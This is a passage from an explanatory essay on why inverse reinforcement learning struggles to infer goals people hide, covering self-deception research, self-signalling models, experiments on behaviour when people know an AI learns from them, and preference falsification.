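An observer that cannot work out a hidden goal may still be able to notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) considers observers that model other people less deeply than those people model them. Such an observer generally cannot infer the other person's intentions correctly, because it cannot represent the true explanation. But it can compare the behaviour it sees with the behaviour it expected. When the two don't match, the paper's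 observer stops relying on its inferences and acts defensively, for example by refusing to continue the game even if that leaves it worse off. In two simulated games, this led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation, partly because the threat of a defensive response discouraged the other player from trying to exploit the observer.

The watched drinker would be easy to catch this way. A learner whose model omits the premium predicts that even a keen trainer will miss the gym on 12 evenings in 100. The drinker misses about two. If the model were right, such a trainer would have about a one in 3,000 chance of missing so few. This is reason to suspect that the model has left something out, although the visits alone can't show whether that is an insurer, an unusually strong love of training, or a friend who comes by every evening.

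A more skilful drinker would avoid suspicion by missing the gym as often as someone who really trains. They could then spend about 12 evenings in 100 at the bar without revealing their goal.

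## What if people hide their motives from themselves?

The drinker who went to the gym because of the insurer knew they would rather be at the bar. They would go back there once the insurer stopped watching, and a learner with records of those evenings could infer what they wanted. But a person in denial believes that training comes first even when they are alone, so there may be no private moment in which they knowingly act on the other motive.

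### How denial differs from lying

A liar knows the truth and says something else, so it is hard to see how one person could be both the liar and the person deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two puzzles that result. The person would have to believe that they mainly want to drink and also believe that they don't. They would also have to carry out a plan to fool themselves without noticing it, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

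Some philosophers keep the comparison with lying by dividing the person into a deceiver and a deceived. One part of the mind may hide the truth from another, or an earlier self may hide it from a later one. In the encyclopedia's example of an earlier self doing this, an official destroys the evidence of a crime and forges a diary. A year later, the official has forgotten doing so and honestly concludes from the diary that they were never involved.

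Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that most self-deception is unintentional. Wanting something to be true affects what people notice, remember and question, which can lead them to a false belief. He cites an experiment in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little, while heavy consumption did not make men more sceptical. Looking harder for flaws in the article, or reading it less carefully, would have been enough to make the threatened women doubt the claim, without their knowing the truth and suppressing it.

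The disagreement matters to a learner because, if part of the person knows the motive, a good enough interview might uncover it. If Mele is right, the gym member may have explained each bar visit by whatever came up that evening and never considered the visits together. An interviewer would then hear the biased conclusion that the member believes, and the learner would have to rely on behaviour, which a wish to think well of oneself can also affect.

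### Actions as evidence about oneself

In 1995, Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model of people who learn what they are like by watching what they do, and who choose partly with the result in mind. They called this self-signalling. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, extended the model to self-deception. It applies to a trait that matters to the person, that they can't discover by introspection, and that their actions might reveal. If θ° is the true value of the trait, the total value of choosing x is

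V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ · Σ v(θ) · p(θ | x)

The first term, u, is what the person gets from x itself. In the second, v(θ) is how good it would feel to learn that the trait has the value θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability the person assigns to θ after seeing themselves choose x. The sum runs over every possible value of the trait, and λ measures how much this news about themselves matters to them.

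In the gym-and-bar case, the trait is what the person really wants from an evening. Suppose they want to drink, so that the bar is worth 1 and the gym 0. They would be pleased to learn that they want to train, so v is 1 for a trainer and 0 for a drinker, and λ is 3. If they take their own actions at face value, they regard an evening at the gym as proof that they want to train and an evening at the bar as proof that they don't:

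Gym: 0 + 3 × 1 = 3

Bar: 1 + 3 × 0 = 1

The gym is ahead by 2, so with β at 2 they go there on 98.2 per cent of evenings, as often as the drinker whose insurer charged 3 for each bar visit. But this person goes just as often when nobody is watching, because they still judge themselves when they are alone. A learner trained only on unobserved evenings would therefore still assign a probability close to 1 to their wanting to train.

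Including self-image in the learner's model helps only if the model also correctly reflects how much self-image matters to the person. The bar example had the same problem, because the learner had no information about how much the person minded being seen there.

The learner would do better to look for evenings on which the choice tells the person nothing about themselves. Suppose a colleague has had bad news and wants company at the bar. Almost anyone would go, so going proves nothing, and the person keeps the opinion of themselves that they had before. If they were 80 per cent sure that they wanted to train, the evening is worth

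Bar with an excuse: 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4

This is more than the 3 they would get from the gym. They go to the bar on 69 per cent of the evenings when they have an excuse and on 1.8 per cent of the others, much like the member who sincerely means to train but finds something always comes up. The same record would fit someone who wants to train but gives in to company. The two might behave differently if invitations became rare. Someone who merely gives in would train more often, while someone who needs the excuse might start looking for one, perhaps by staying at the office until the colleague leaves.

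Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also consider people who know that they do this. Such a person learns nothing from going to the gym, since they would have gone even if they wanted to drink. They remain 80 per cent sure, which makes the gym worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The bar without an excuse is still worth only 1, because going there would convince them that they do want to drink. They therefore keep going to the gym although it no longer reassures them. This is another example of pooling, in which the same person is both customer and insurer.

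The paper's example is a doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years of work, who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish, she threw her drink at him. She may have believed what she said. Or she may have had a fair idea of her prospects and doubted her own announcement, but been unable to bear saying the opposite.

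### The cold-water experiment

The best-known evidence for self-signalling is older than the model. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer, healthier life. They told some students that people with the better type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and told the others the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water.

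Most students' tolerance changed in whichever direction meant good news. Keeping an arm in the water longer can't make anyone's heart healthier, so the only thing the students gained was the good news.

According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 of the 38 participants denied deliberately changing their time. Nine admitted it, though many of them claimed that the water had changed temperature. Sixty per cent of the deniers believed they had the healthier heart, compared with 20 per cent of those who admitted trying. At a later colloquium, reported by the Stanford University News Service, Tversky explained that people who know they forced the result can't treat it as a diagnosis, so they have to deny the effort to themselves before they can conclude that they are healthy.

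The change in tolerance is stronger evidence than the denials. The two percentages represent about 17 of 29 people and 2 of 9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Students who lied to the experimenters about trying might also have lied about feeling healthy. The experiment therefore shows fairly well that people will adjust their own evidence, but less clearly that they hide the adjustment from themselves.

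Later experiments found similar behaviour, though none repeated the cold-water study exactly. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women changed how much pain they tolerated when this seemed to predict good skin in later life, but their reports of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. A second experiment found the same pattern in people who searched for hidden pictures and believed their performance reflected their self-control. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people attribute an action partly to their own choice and partly to influences outside their control, and shift the balance to suit themselves. The gym member does this when attributing an evening at the bar entirely to a colleague's bad news.

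Such shifts need some room for doubt. In four experiments in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010), participants followed dots on a screen as quickly as they could after hearing that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague rather than exact. A gym member who saw an exact count of their bar visits might find it harder to believe that training comes first.

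### Changing an answer to keep a hope alive

In the cold-water study, self-deception did the students little harm beyond some discomfort. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed an experiment in which people would lose money by deceiving themselves, and in which the researchers knew what each person had thought beforehand.

They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. The correct answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned two cents. The students then went through the same characters in a different order, guessing whether each one would look male or female before they saw it and classifying it afterwards. A correct guess also earned two cents. The students didn't learn their results until the end.

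Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character they had earlier classified as female. Calling it male now would make their guess seem right. But the answer key is fixed, so changing the classification only makes them more likely to lose two cents for a wrong answer.

For one group of students, the researchers offered a $40 bonus to the three who classified most accurately. For the other, it went to the three who guessed most accurately, which gave students a stronger reason to want their guesses to be right. The researchers compared how often students changed a classification to agree with their guess and how often they changed one to disagree with it, which measures ordinary inconsistency:

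| What earned the $40 bonus | Changed to agree with the guess | Changed to disagree with the guess | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate classification | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guessing | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

The bias was statistically significant for 53 per cent of students in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The 30 most biased students were the most accurate at first, matching the answer key on 66.2 per cent of characters. In the second round their accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent.

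These 30 students' classifications of characters also matched their guesses 76 per cent of the time, although a blind guess is right only about half the time. They were no more confident after a match, but moderately biased students, whose classifications matched their guesses 63 per cent of the time, did become more confident. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that a small bias goes unnoticed and provides comfort, while a large one is too obvious to be convincing. The most biased students seemed to act like the doctoral student who can't bring herself to say that she won't finish. But the researchers inferred the students' awareness from how often they confirmed their guesses and did not measure it directly.

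Carelessness doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups, since only the bonus differed. If some students thought, despite the instructions, that their own classification decided whether a guess counted as correct, that would explain the difference without self-deception.

### Does any part of the person know?

Mele accepts that the students in the cold-water study were trying to change their results and sincerely believed that they weren't. He argues that their wish for a healthy heart caused both the trying and the false belief, without any intention to deceive. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this attributes too much to a bias. To shift the result in the right direction, they argue, some part of the student has to register both how long they would naturally last and how long they need to last. Shifting the result also means producing false evidence, not just interpreting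 real evidence generously. They add that a bias alone wouldn't explain why people become so upset when someone challenges the belief.

They also describe more direct evidence that people can register what they deny. After a stroke, one patient seemed unaware of anything on his left. In tests he denied that there were targets on that side, but he answered much faster when a target was there than when there was none, as if he had already found it and could stop searching. In another experiment, people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice often showed a change in skin conductance, suggesting that they had detected it. Mele objects that such a bodily reaction needn't amount to a belief.

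Even if the stroke patient did know about the target, the case is only limited encouragement for inverse reinforcement learning, because the patient would have been hiding a fact that the researchers could check. They had put the target there. In the experiments on hearts and Korean characters, the researchers had supplied the motive, so they could measure how far it distorted people's behaviour. The gym member's motive is unknown, and it is what inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover.

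### The hidden motive or the endorsed one

Even if a learner could establish that the member enjoys drinking, sincerely wants to be someone who trains, and feels better about themselves after going to the gym, it would still have to decide which of these to treat as the goal. More observation wouldn't settle this, because many combinations of goals and errors fit any behaviour.

One answer is that the hidden motive is the person's real goal and the motive they profess is only presentation. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to be unaware of their true motives because a sincere person deceives others more easily. On that view, people who deny a motive even to themselves are concealing it without having to pretend.

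Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, argues that people commonly hide their motives from themselves. Under social pressure, they express preferences they don't hold, and may hide even the pressure from themselves. As a result, she says, the preferences people express are rarely what they value for its own sake. She points out that professed values have changed between historical periods by more than human genes could have, and that children express preferences less typical of their culture than adults do. Many people also say they want things they have no motivation to pursue, or claim not to mind which restaurant they go to when they would enjoy some much more than others. If Taylor is right, a learner can't correct the error by collecting more statements, because people under the same pressure will all misstate their preferences in the same direction. She also doubts that people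 who deeply falsify their own preferences could build an AI system that serves human values, since somebody's actual wants have to guide the work.

The best reply is that social pressure can create a value as well as hide one. Someone whose parents made them exercise may come to love it, and that love is real even though it began with pressure. Taylor's other signs also have ordinary explanations. People who want to write a paper but don't start may be discounting the future, as Alice was, and people's values may change because their circumstances do. Taylor accepts that some important values are collective. The estimates she cites, including one that most adults radically falsify their preferences, are impressions. Surveys that compare public with private answers would be better evidence, but even perfectly private answers would show only what people hide from others, not what they hide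 from themselves.

The opposite answer is that the goal people endorse is the real one. The gym member paid for a year and packs a bag every morning, so a system that booked evenings at the bar would undo a plan they made for themselves. But the endorsement may be part of the denial. The doctoral student endorsed finishing her dissertation, and if she was only protecting herself from the alternative, a supervisor who took her at her word would not have helped her.

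A natural compromise is to ask what the person would endorse if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises this question about someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a system should help them to smoke. It is at least clear what fact the smoker is missing, but the gym member is missing a fact about themselves. If told they had gone to the bar on 70 of the last 100 evenings, they might give up the drinking or the claim that training comes first. Nobody can tell in advance which, and the conversation itself might change what they want.

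### Self-image as something people want

Self-image could also be a goal in its own right. In Bodner and Prelec's equation, good news about oneself adds to the value of a choice, just as an enjoyable evening does. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy rejects the term "self-deception" for what the students did in the cold-water study. He thinks wanting evidence of one's good fortune is one form of rationality and wanting to cause it is another. He compares the students to Calvinists who did good works as a sign that God had already chosen them.

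Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also suggest that self-signalling can help people persist. A day's work on a dissertation makes little visible progress, so people who rewarded themselves only for results might give up. They keep going because they can take a good day as a sign that they are the sort of person who finishes. If so, a system that dismissed the gym member's pride in going as an illusion might remove their motivation to go.

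However, a learner that simply adds self-image to the reward function will run into trouble when it acts on what it has learned. When the person chooses for themselves, the gym is worth 3 and the bar 1. If an app books the evening, going to the gym no longer tells the person anything about what they want. They remain 80 per cent sure that they want to train wherever they end up:

Gym, booked by the app: 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

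Bar, booked by the app: 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4

The bar is now ahead by 1. An app that had correctly learned to predict the person's choices would send them to the gym, where they would have a worse evening and get no satisfaction from having chosen it. If the app booked the bar instead and explained that they seemed to prefer drinking, it would tell them what they were trying not to learn. A learner would need to separate the two terms of the equation, but a record of free choices gives only their sum.

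### Values that are not settled

All of these answers assume that the person has definite goals, even if it is unclear which ones should count. Stuart Armstrong questions this in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, where he objects to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that the human knows the true reward function and only has to communicate it. He thinks people instead have a collection of partial models, each with clear preferences about familiar situations. A complete reward function would have to be constructed from these partial models.

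Armstrong's example is a person who tells an AI system that they want money and, when it asks whether they are sure, says yes. A system that assumes people know their own reward function accepts this answer and sets out to maximise money. One that assumes people have partial models would ask about cases in which money doesn't bring what it usually brings, such as being rich but unable to buy anything and despised by everyone. The person had just never considered a world in which money was useless, and wasn't lying or in denial. Armstrong concedes that the usual assumption is harmless in many circumstances, and that trying to combine someone's partial models might fail.

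De Font-Reaulx did not write in reply to Armstrong, but he gives a reason to think that unconsidered values may still be definite. He defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. These values are also predictable because most of them depend on others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, since it would threaten his health. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

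V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference in expected value that o makes through its effect on another outcome x. A learner that worked out why someone wants money could therefore predict that they wouldn't want it in Armstrong's strange world.

This reply is persuasive for scorpions and money, where everyone can see what depends on what, but it is less helpful in cases of denial. The gym member could value training for their health or for what it proves about them, and they would name health either way. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think that a self-deceived person neither fully believes nor fully disbelieves what they say. If motives can be indeterminate in the same way, there may be no fact about which reason is the member's own until they have to choose between them.

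### Doing without preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a person's preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems, however well a learner can infer them. People construct preferences from their reasons and values when they face a choice, so preferences vary with context and over time. People may also have no rate at which they would trade one value for another. The member might care about both company and health, yet accept no number of evenings out in exchange for a year of poor health, and a single reward function can't represent that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

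They propose replacing preferences with standards suited to a system's role, negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They present this as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it. De Font-Reaulx shares one of their complaints, that utility functions leave out why people value things, but he thinks a richer model of preferences would fix this.

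When a person is in denial, the proposal lets others agree on how an assistant should behave without first discovering the person's true motive. An app could book the evenings the member asked for on Sunday, show them their attendance record if they wanted to see it, and never send them to the bar based on a guess about their hidden desires.

But a good assistant still has to know a lot about what people want, and always following the Sunday plan comes close to treating the endorsed goal as the real one. That would suit a member who wants help to drink less, but not one who has never liked the gym and asks for it every Sunday because their family would otherwise be ashamed of them. The app would receive the same kind of request from both.

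## Do people act differently when they know they are being watched or learned from?

The strongest argument for using inverse reinforcement learning on people who hide their goals is that behavior is harder to fake than words. If two members send an app the same request every Sunday, the app could still look at where each of them goes during the week. Anyone can tell an app that they prefer training, but going to the gym three evenings a week takes time, money and effort, and most people won't keep that up just to make an impression.

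Behaviour can also reveal values that people would struggle to put into words. Children learn much of what their culture values by watching what others do. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) propose that AI systems should learn this way too, rather than from adults' answers to questions about moral dilemmas.

But people will fake actions too if they have enough to gain, as the drinkers did when the insurer was watching. Researchers can find out how real people behave by offering two groups the same choices and telling only one group that a system will learn from what they do.

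### Bargaining with an AI that learns

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Someone who cared only about money would therefore accept any offer above zero. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments in which some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Those who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

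*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Participants in the training group expected to face the AI they were training in a later session, and they rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The published statistics imply a fairly small difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training an AI for themselves, and both differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

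Rejecting an offer cost participants very little, because they received only 5 per cent of the amount from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI would learn from them, and some of the change may have come from feeling watched. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool has suggested that the setting may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

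None of these experiments used IRL, but it is possible to estimate what a standard learner would infer. Suppose people reject a $2 offer 40 per cent of the time in ordinary play and 60 per cent of the time when training an AI. Suppose also that the learner measures their dislike of an unfair offer in dollars and assumes that β is 1:

Ordinary play: 2 + ln(0.4 / 0.6) = $1.59

Training an AI: 2 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) = $2.41

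A system that learned from ordinary play would accept $2 on the person's behalf, while one that learned from the training sessions would refuse it. The learner would attribute the difference to a stronger preference for fairness, although only the participants' beliefs about how their data would be used had changed.

The higher figure might still be the better guide to how people want an AI to behave. Someone can accept a bad deal for themselves but not want a machine to offer such deals to everyone. But the learner then has to distinguish people's own choices from lessons for the machine, and the rejections look the same in either case.

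Telling people that recording has stopped may not restore their ordinary behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, participants who had trained an AI returned for another session and learned that their responses would not be used for training. They still rejected unfair offers more often, which Treiman and her colleagues interpret as a new habit.

Assuming that participants teach strategically would not solve the problem either. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, reversed the AI's role so that it learned from participants how to respond to proposals people would make in a later session. Participants who taught it to accept low offers could keep more of the money later, and accepting those offers would also earn them more straight away. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. A learner that assumed they had planned for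 both sessions would conclude that they were willing to give up even more money for fairness than they had appeared to be. More likely, many of them weren't thinking about the later session.

Many people may not react to being learned from at all. In the first of two experiments in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to let their choices train an AI and could read how the training would work. Most agreed, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Since participants chose whether to read, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. In the second experiment, brief and detailed explanations had similar effects. A company that trains an AI on its customers' behaviour would therefore probably have an unlabelled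 mixture of ordinary choices and choices meant to teach the AI.

### Playing music for an algorithm

People have a more practical reason to influence a system that chooses what they will see or hear next. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited. Everyone listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give particular weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about it.

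People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. Some of this difference may come from people simply following a hint. But the group told about listening time used about 3 fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing, even though their instructions did not mention those buttons. It seems that people normally assume a music service is counting their likes, and use them less when they think it isn't.

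Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were sorting through the music quickly to give the algorithm more information. A standard learner that treated listening time as a measure of enjoyment would probably infer that they liked the songs less. That inference would be wrong on average, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and drew everyone's songs from the same collection.

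The same action could mean opposite things for different people. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Another avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't fill their feed with the same artist. Others used a browser's private mode to look up anything embarrassing. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists similar tactics from earlier research, including ignoring content one likes and searching for new keywords to change a feed. A standard learner would wrongly infer from the thumbs-up that the first person liked the song, though it might still recommend the right bands. The second person's restraint would hide their enjoyment altogether, as they intended.

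About 47 per cent of participants described doing something like this on their own accounts, 28 per cent said they did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47 per cent figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of "talking" to an algorithm and "hiding" things from it, which may have prompted some people to recall doing so.

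The experiment measured averages, so it can't show how many people changed their behaviour. The researchers also told participants what the algorithm was tracking, which music services rarely do. Age made little consistent difference, but people who often used music services responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations, adding 4.7 likes and dislikes compared with 1.5 for occasional users. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the people who supply the most data also do the most to shape what a system learns from it.

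### Giving when somebody asks

In the music experiment, people changed their behavior to affect what came next. People may also act to avoid disappointing someone in front of them. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, studied this with a door-to-door fundraising campaign. Some households received a flyer in advance with the exact time of the visit, so people who enjoyed giving could make sure to be home and people who disliked saying no could avoid the fundraiser.

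The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When it included a box to tick for declining the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent, mainly because people made fewer gifts of under $10. From these results and a related experiment, the researchers estimated that refusing a fundraiser felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was in-state and $1.40 if it was out-of-state. They also estimated that the campaigns left the people approached worse off on average.

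A standard IRL learner that observed only the unannounced visits would probably treat every gift as evidence of generosity. Suppose someone cares nothing for the charity but would feel $3.80 worse if they refused, and a $2 gift is enough to avoid that feeling. They give $2 and are $1.80 better off than if they had refused. The learner infers that supporting the charity is worth at least $2 to them, and a system acting on that inference might set up a monthly donation. The person paid only to avoid an awkward conversation, so the gift misleads the learner even though it cost real money, which is supposed to make actions more reliable evidence than words.

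The flyer separated the two motives by changing how easily people could avoid being asked. Recording more of the usual visits would not have separated them.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

The experiment by Oliveira and colleagues shows how researchers collect behaviour for IRL in practice, and how the same mixture of motives can enter the data. They recruited 300 US adults through paid research platforms. Of these, 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Each person controlled a chef in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* and had 60 seconds per round to deliver as many onion soups as possible. A computer controlled a second chef in the other half of the kitchen.

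In the first round, the participant had the better half of the kitchen, where the onions were close to the stove. They could leave onions on a small bridge for the other chef, but this left less time to make their own soups. The game recorded the position of everything in the kitchen, each chef's actions, the time and the scores. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, though the two groups overlapped a great deal. Gender, age, race and political views together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing.

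Oliveira and colleagues then applied IRL to each group's recordings, using a neural network to represent the reward function. Both reward functions gave a high value to having onions in the pot, which is what the game asks players to do. The Latino group's function gave more value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. The researchers compared the groups by dividing the average learned reward for a sequence of sharing actions by the average for a sequence of cooking actions. This ratio was higher for the Latino group than for the White group. It was highest for a model trained on a player who shared every onion and lowest for one trained on a player who shared none.

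The learner therefore captured a real difference in behaviour, but it could not establish why people shared. A reward for putting an onion on the bridge could represent concern for the other chef, discomfort at ignoring a request, or a wish to look generous. The other chef called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed, much as a fundraiser rings the doorbell, and participants had reason to expect that researchers would look at how they played. Researchers could test how much the requests mattered by letting players switch them off, which would serve the same purpose as the box on the flyer.

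Participants also shared more after being helped. In the second round, they had the worse side of the kitchen, and the computer-controlled chef gave onions to a randomly chosen half of them. When they returned to the better side in the third round, those who had received onions shared more than they had in the first round, while the others showed no detectable change. A standard learner with a single fixed reward function would probably average over this change or infer that the helped group had become more altruistic, but returning a favour explains the change at least as well.

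### Reading, searching and liking in public

In June 2013, newspapers published details of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which let researchers compare people's behaviour before and after they learned of it. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) examined Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found an immediate drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, followed by a change in the longer-term trend.

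A learner that treated searches and page views as signs of interest would probably infer that many people had become less curious about these subjects that summer. Some may well have, since interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and neither study could rule this out by assigning surveillance at random. But the news alone doesn't easily explain why the decline in searches depended on how risky people thought a term was. The records also can't show whether people stopped reading or found a more private way to do it.

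Greater privacy does not always change behaviour. When the social network X began hiding who had liked a post, people could in principle support controversial posts with less risk. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no increase in engagement with such posts. In its user study, 203 people said how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. Their answers hardly differed, even for topics that could damage someone's reputation.

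This is weaker evidence than a record of what participants actually did, since they were predicting their own behaviour and may not have wanted to admit that an audience affects them. The researchers also found that many users may not have noticed the change at first. Still, if people behave as they said they would, a standard learner would infer much the same preferences from public and private likes. That would be good news for IRL on X, at least when the audience is other users. The company can still see who liked what, so the change gave anyone worried about the company no new reason to be open.

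### Public support and private opinion

People under social pressure may change what they say as well as what they do. The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known theory of this in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term "preference falsification" for people misrepresenting their preferences under social pressure. In his account, a person deciding what to say in public weighs which outcome they want, how others will treat them for saying it, and how much they dislike being untrue to themselves. In a large group, one person's statement rarely affects the outcome, so the choice often depends on the other two considerations.

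What other people say affects how much a person's reputation would suffer for speaking honestly, and this can keep a whole group silent. Suppose ten colleagues all privately dislike a compulsory lunchtime gym class. One will complain whatever happens. Two will complain once they have heard two other people do so, and the remaining seven need to hear three, four, and so on up to nine. Only the first person complains, and the class appears to be popular with the other nine. Now suppose that one of the two who were waiting for a second complaint becomes a little braver and needs to hear only one. That person complains, which prompts the next person to do so, and this continues until all ten have complained.

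A standard learner that treated these statements as sincere would probably infer that nine people liked the class and then suddenly changed their minds, even though nobody's opinion changed. Kuran used this kind of model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

In Kuran's theory, people falsify their preferences through actions as well as words, such as by attending rallies, joining organisations and displaying slogans. He discusses Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who puts a Communist slogan in his shop window because he would get into trouble if he didn't. A learner that observed him do this every year would become steadily more certain that he supported the party.

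### How much do people misreport?

Kuran's theory explains how people in a society could hide their opinions but not how often they do so. To estimate this, researchers need a way to ask a question without learning any individual's answer. In a list experiment, they randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20 per cent admit this when asked directly, the 10-percentage-point gap is an estimate of misreporting.

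*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined the results of thirty years of published and unpublished list experiments and compared them with answers to direct questions. The gaps were typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and close to zero in some areas. They were much smaller than one would expect if most people routinely hid their opinions, as some of the more pessimistic accounts of preference falsification suggest.

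They also set out when to expect people to misreport. The person must have in mind someone whose reaction matters, such as the interviewer, a neighbour or the police. They must believe that this other party could learn their answer and would prefer a particular one, and that giving a different answer would have bad consequences. People can therefore answer a sensitive-sounding question honestly because they expect no such consequences. The insurer's customers meet every condition, while someone rating films for a recommendation service may meet none.

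List experiments are imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. If 1,000 people take part and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the same number of people answer a direct question and 20 per cent say yes, the margin is about 2.5 points. One list experiment often can't distinguish moderate misreporting from none, so combining many of them helps. Some people may also distrust the list and misreport their count.

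People may also answer differently when a machine asks the questions. Treiman and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a 2022 study by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, which found that people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than to a person. People might be less embarrassed to admit something to a machine, but they may also feel less guilty about lying to it for gain.

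A small average gap can also conceal a serious problem for the people who have something to hide. Suppose 5 per cent of a population holds an unpopular view and denies it, and everyone else answers honestly:

| People who hold the view | People who admit it | Share of holders who deny it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 55% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 6% | 1% | 83% |

The gap is 5 percentage points in every row. A learner that believed everyone's answer would be right about 95 out of 100 people in every row, but in the last row it would be wrong about five out of every six people who hold the view. A list experiment could show that these people exist, but it never records an individual's answer, so the learner could not use it to identify them.

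## Can people gain by misreporting preferences, and can rules prevent it?

A system that acts for particular people can't rely on list experiments, because it has to know what each person wants. It usually has to ask them directly, but its designers can look for a strategyproof procedure, where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Economists have studied such procedures for decades, mostly for voting, and their results apply to machines that learn from people's answers.

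### An answer is also an action

Asking people what they want may seem to make a behavioural model unnecessary. But the learner still has to assume something about why people answer as they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a learner can treat comparisons, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options. It matches each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, and then applies the Boltzmann formula to answers instead of actions:

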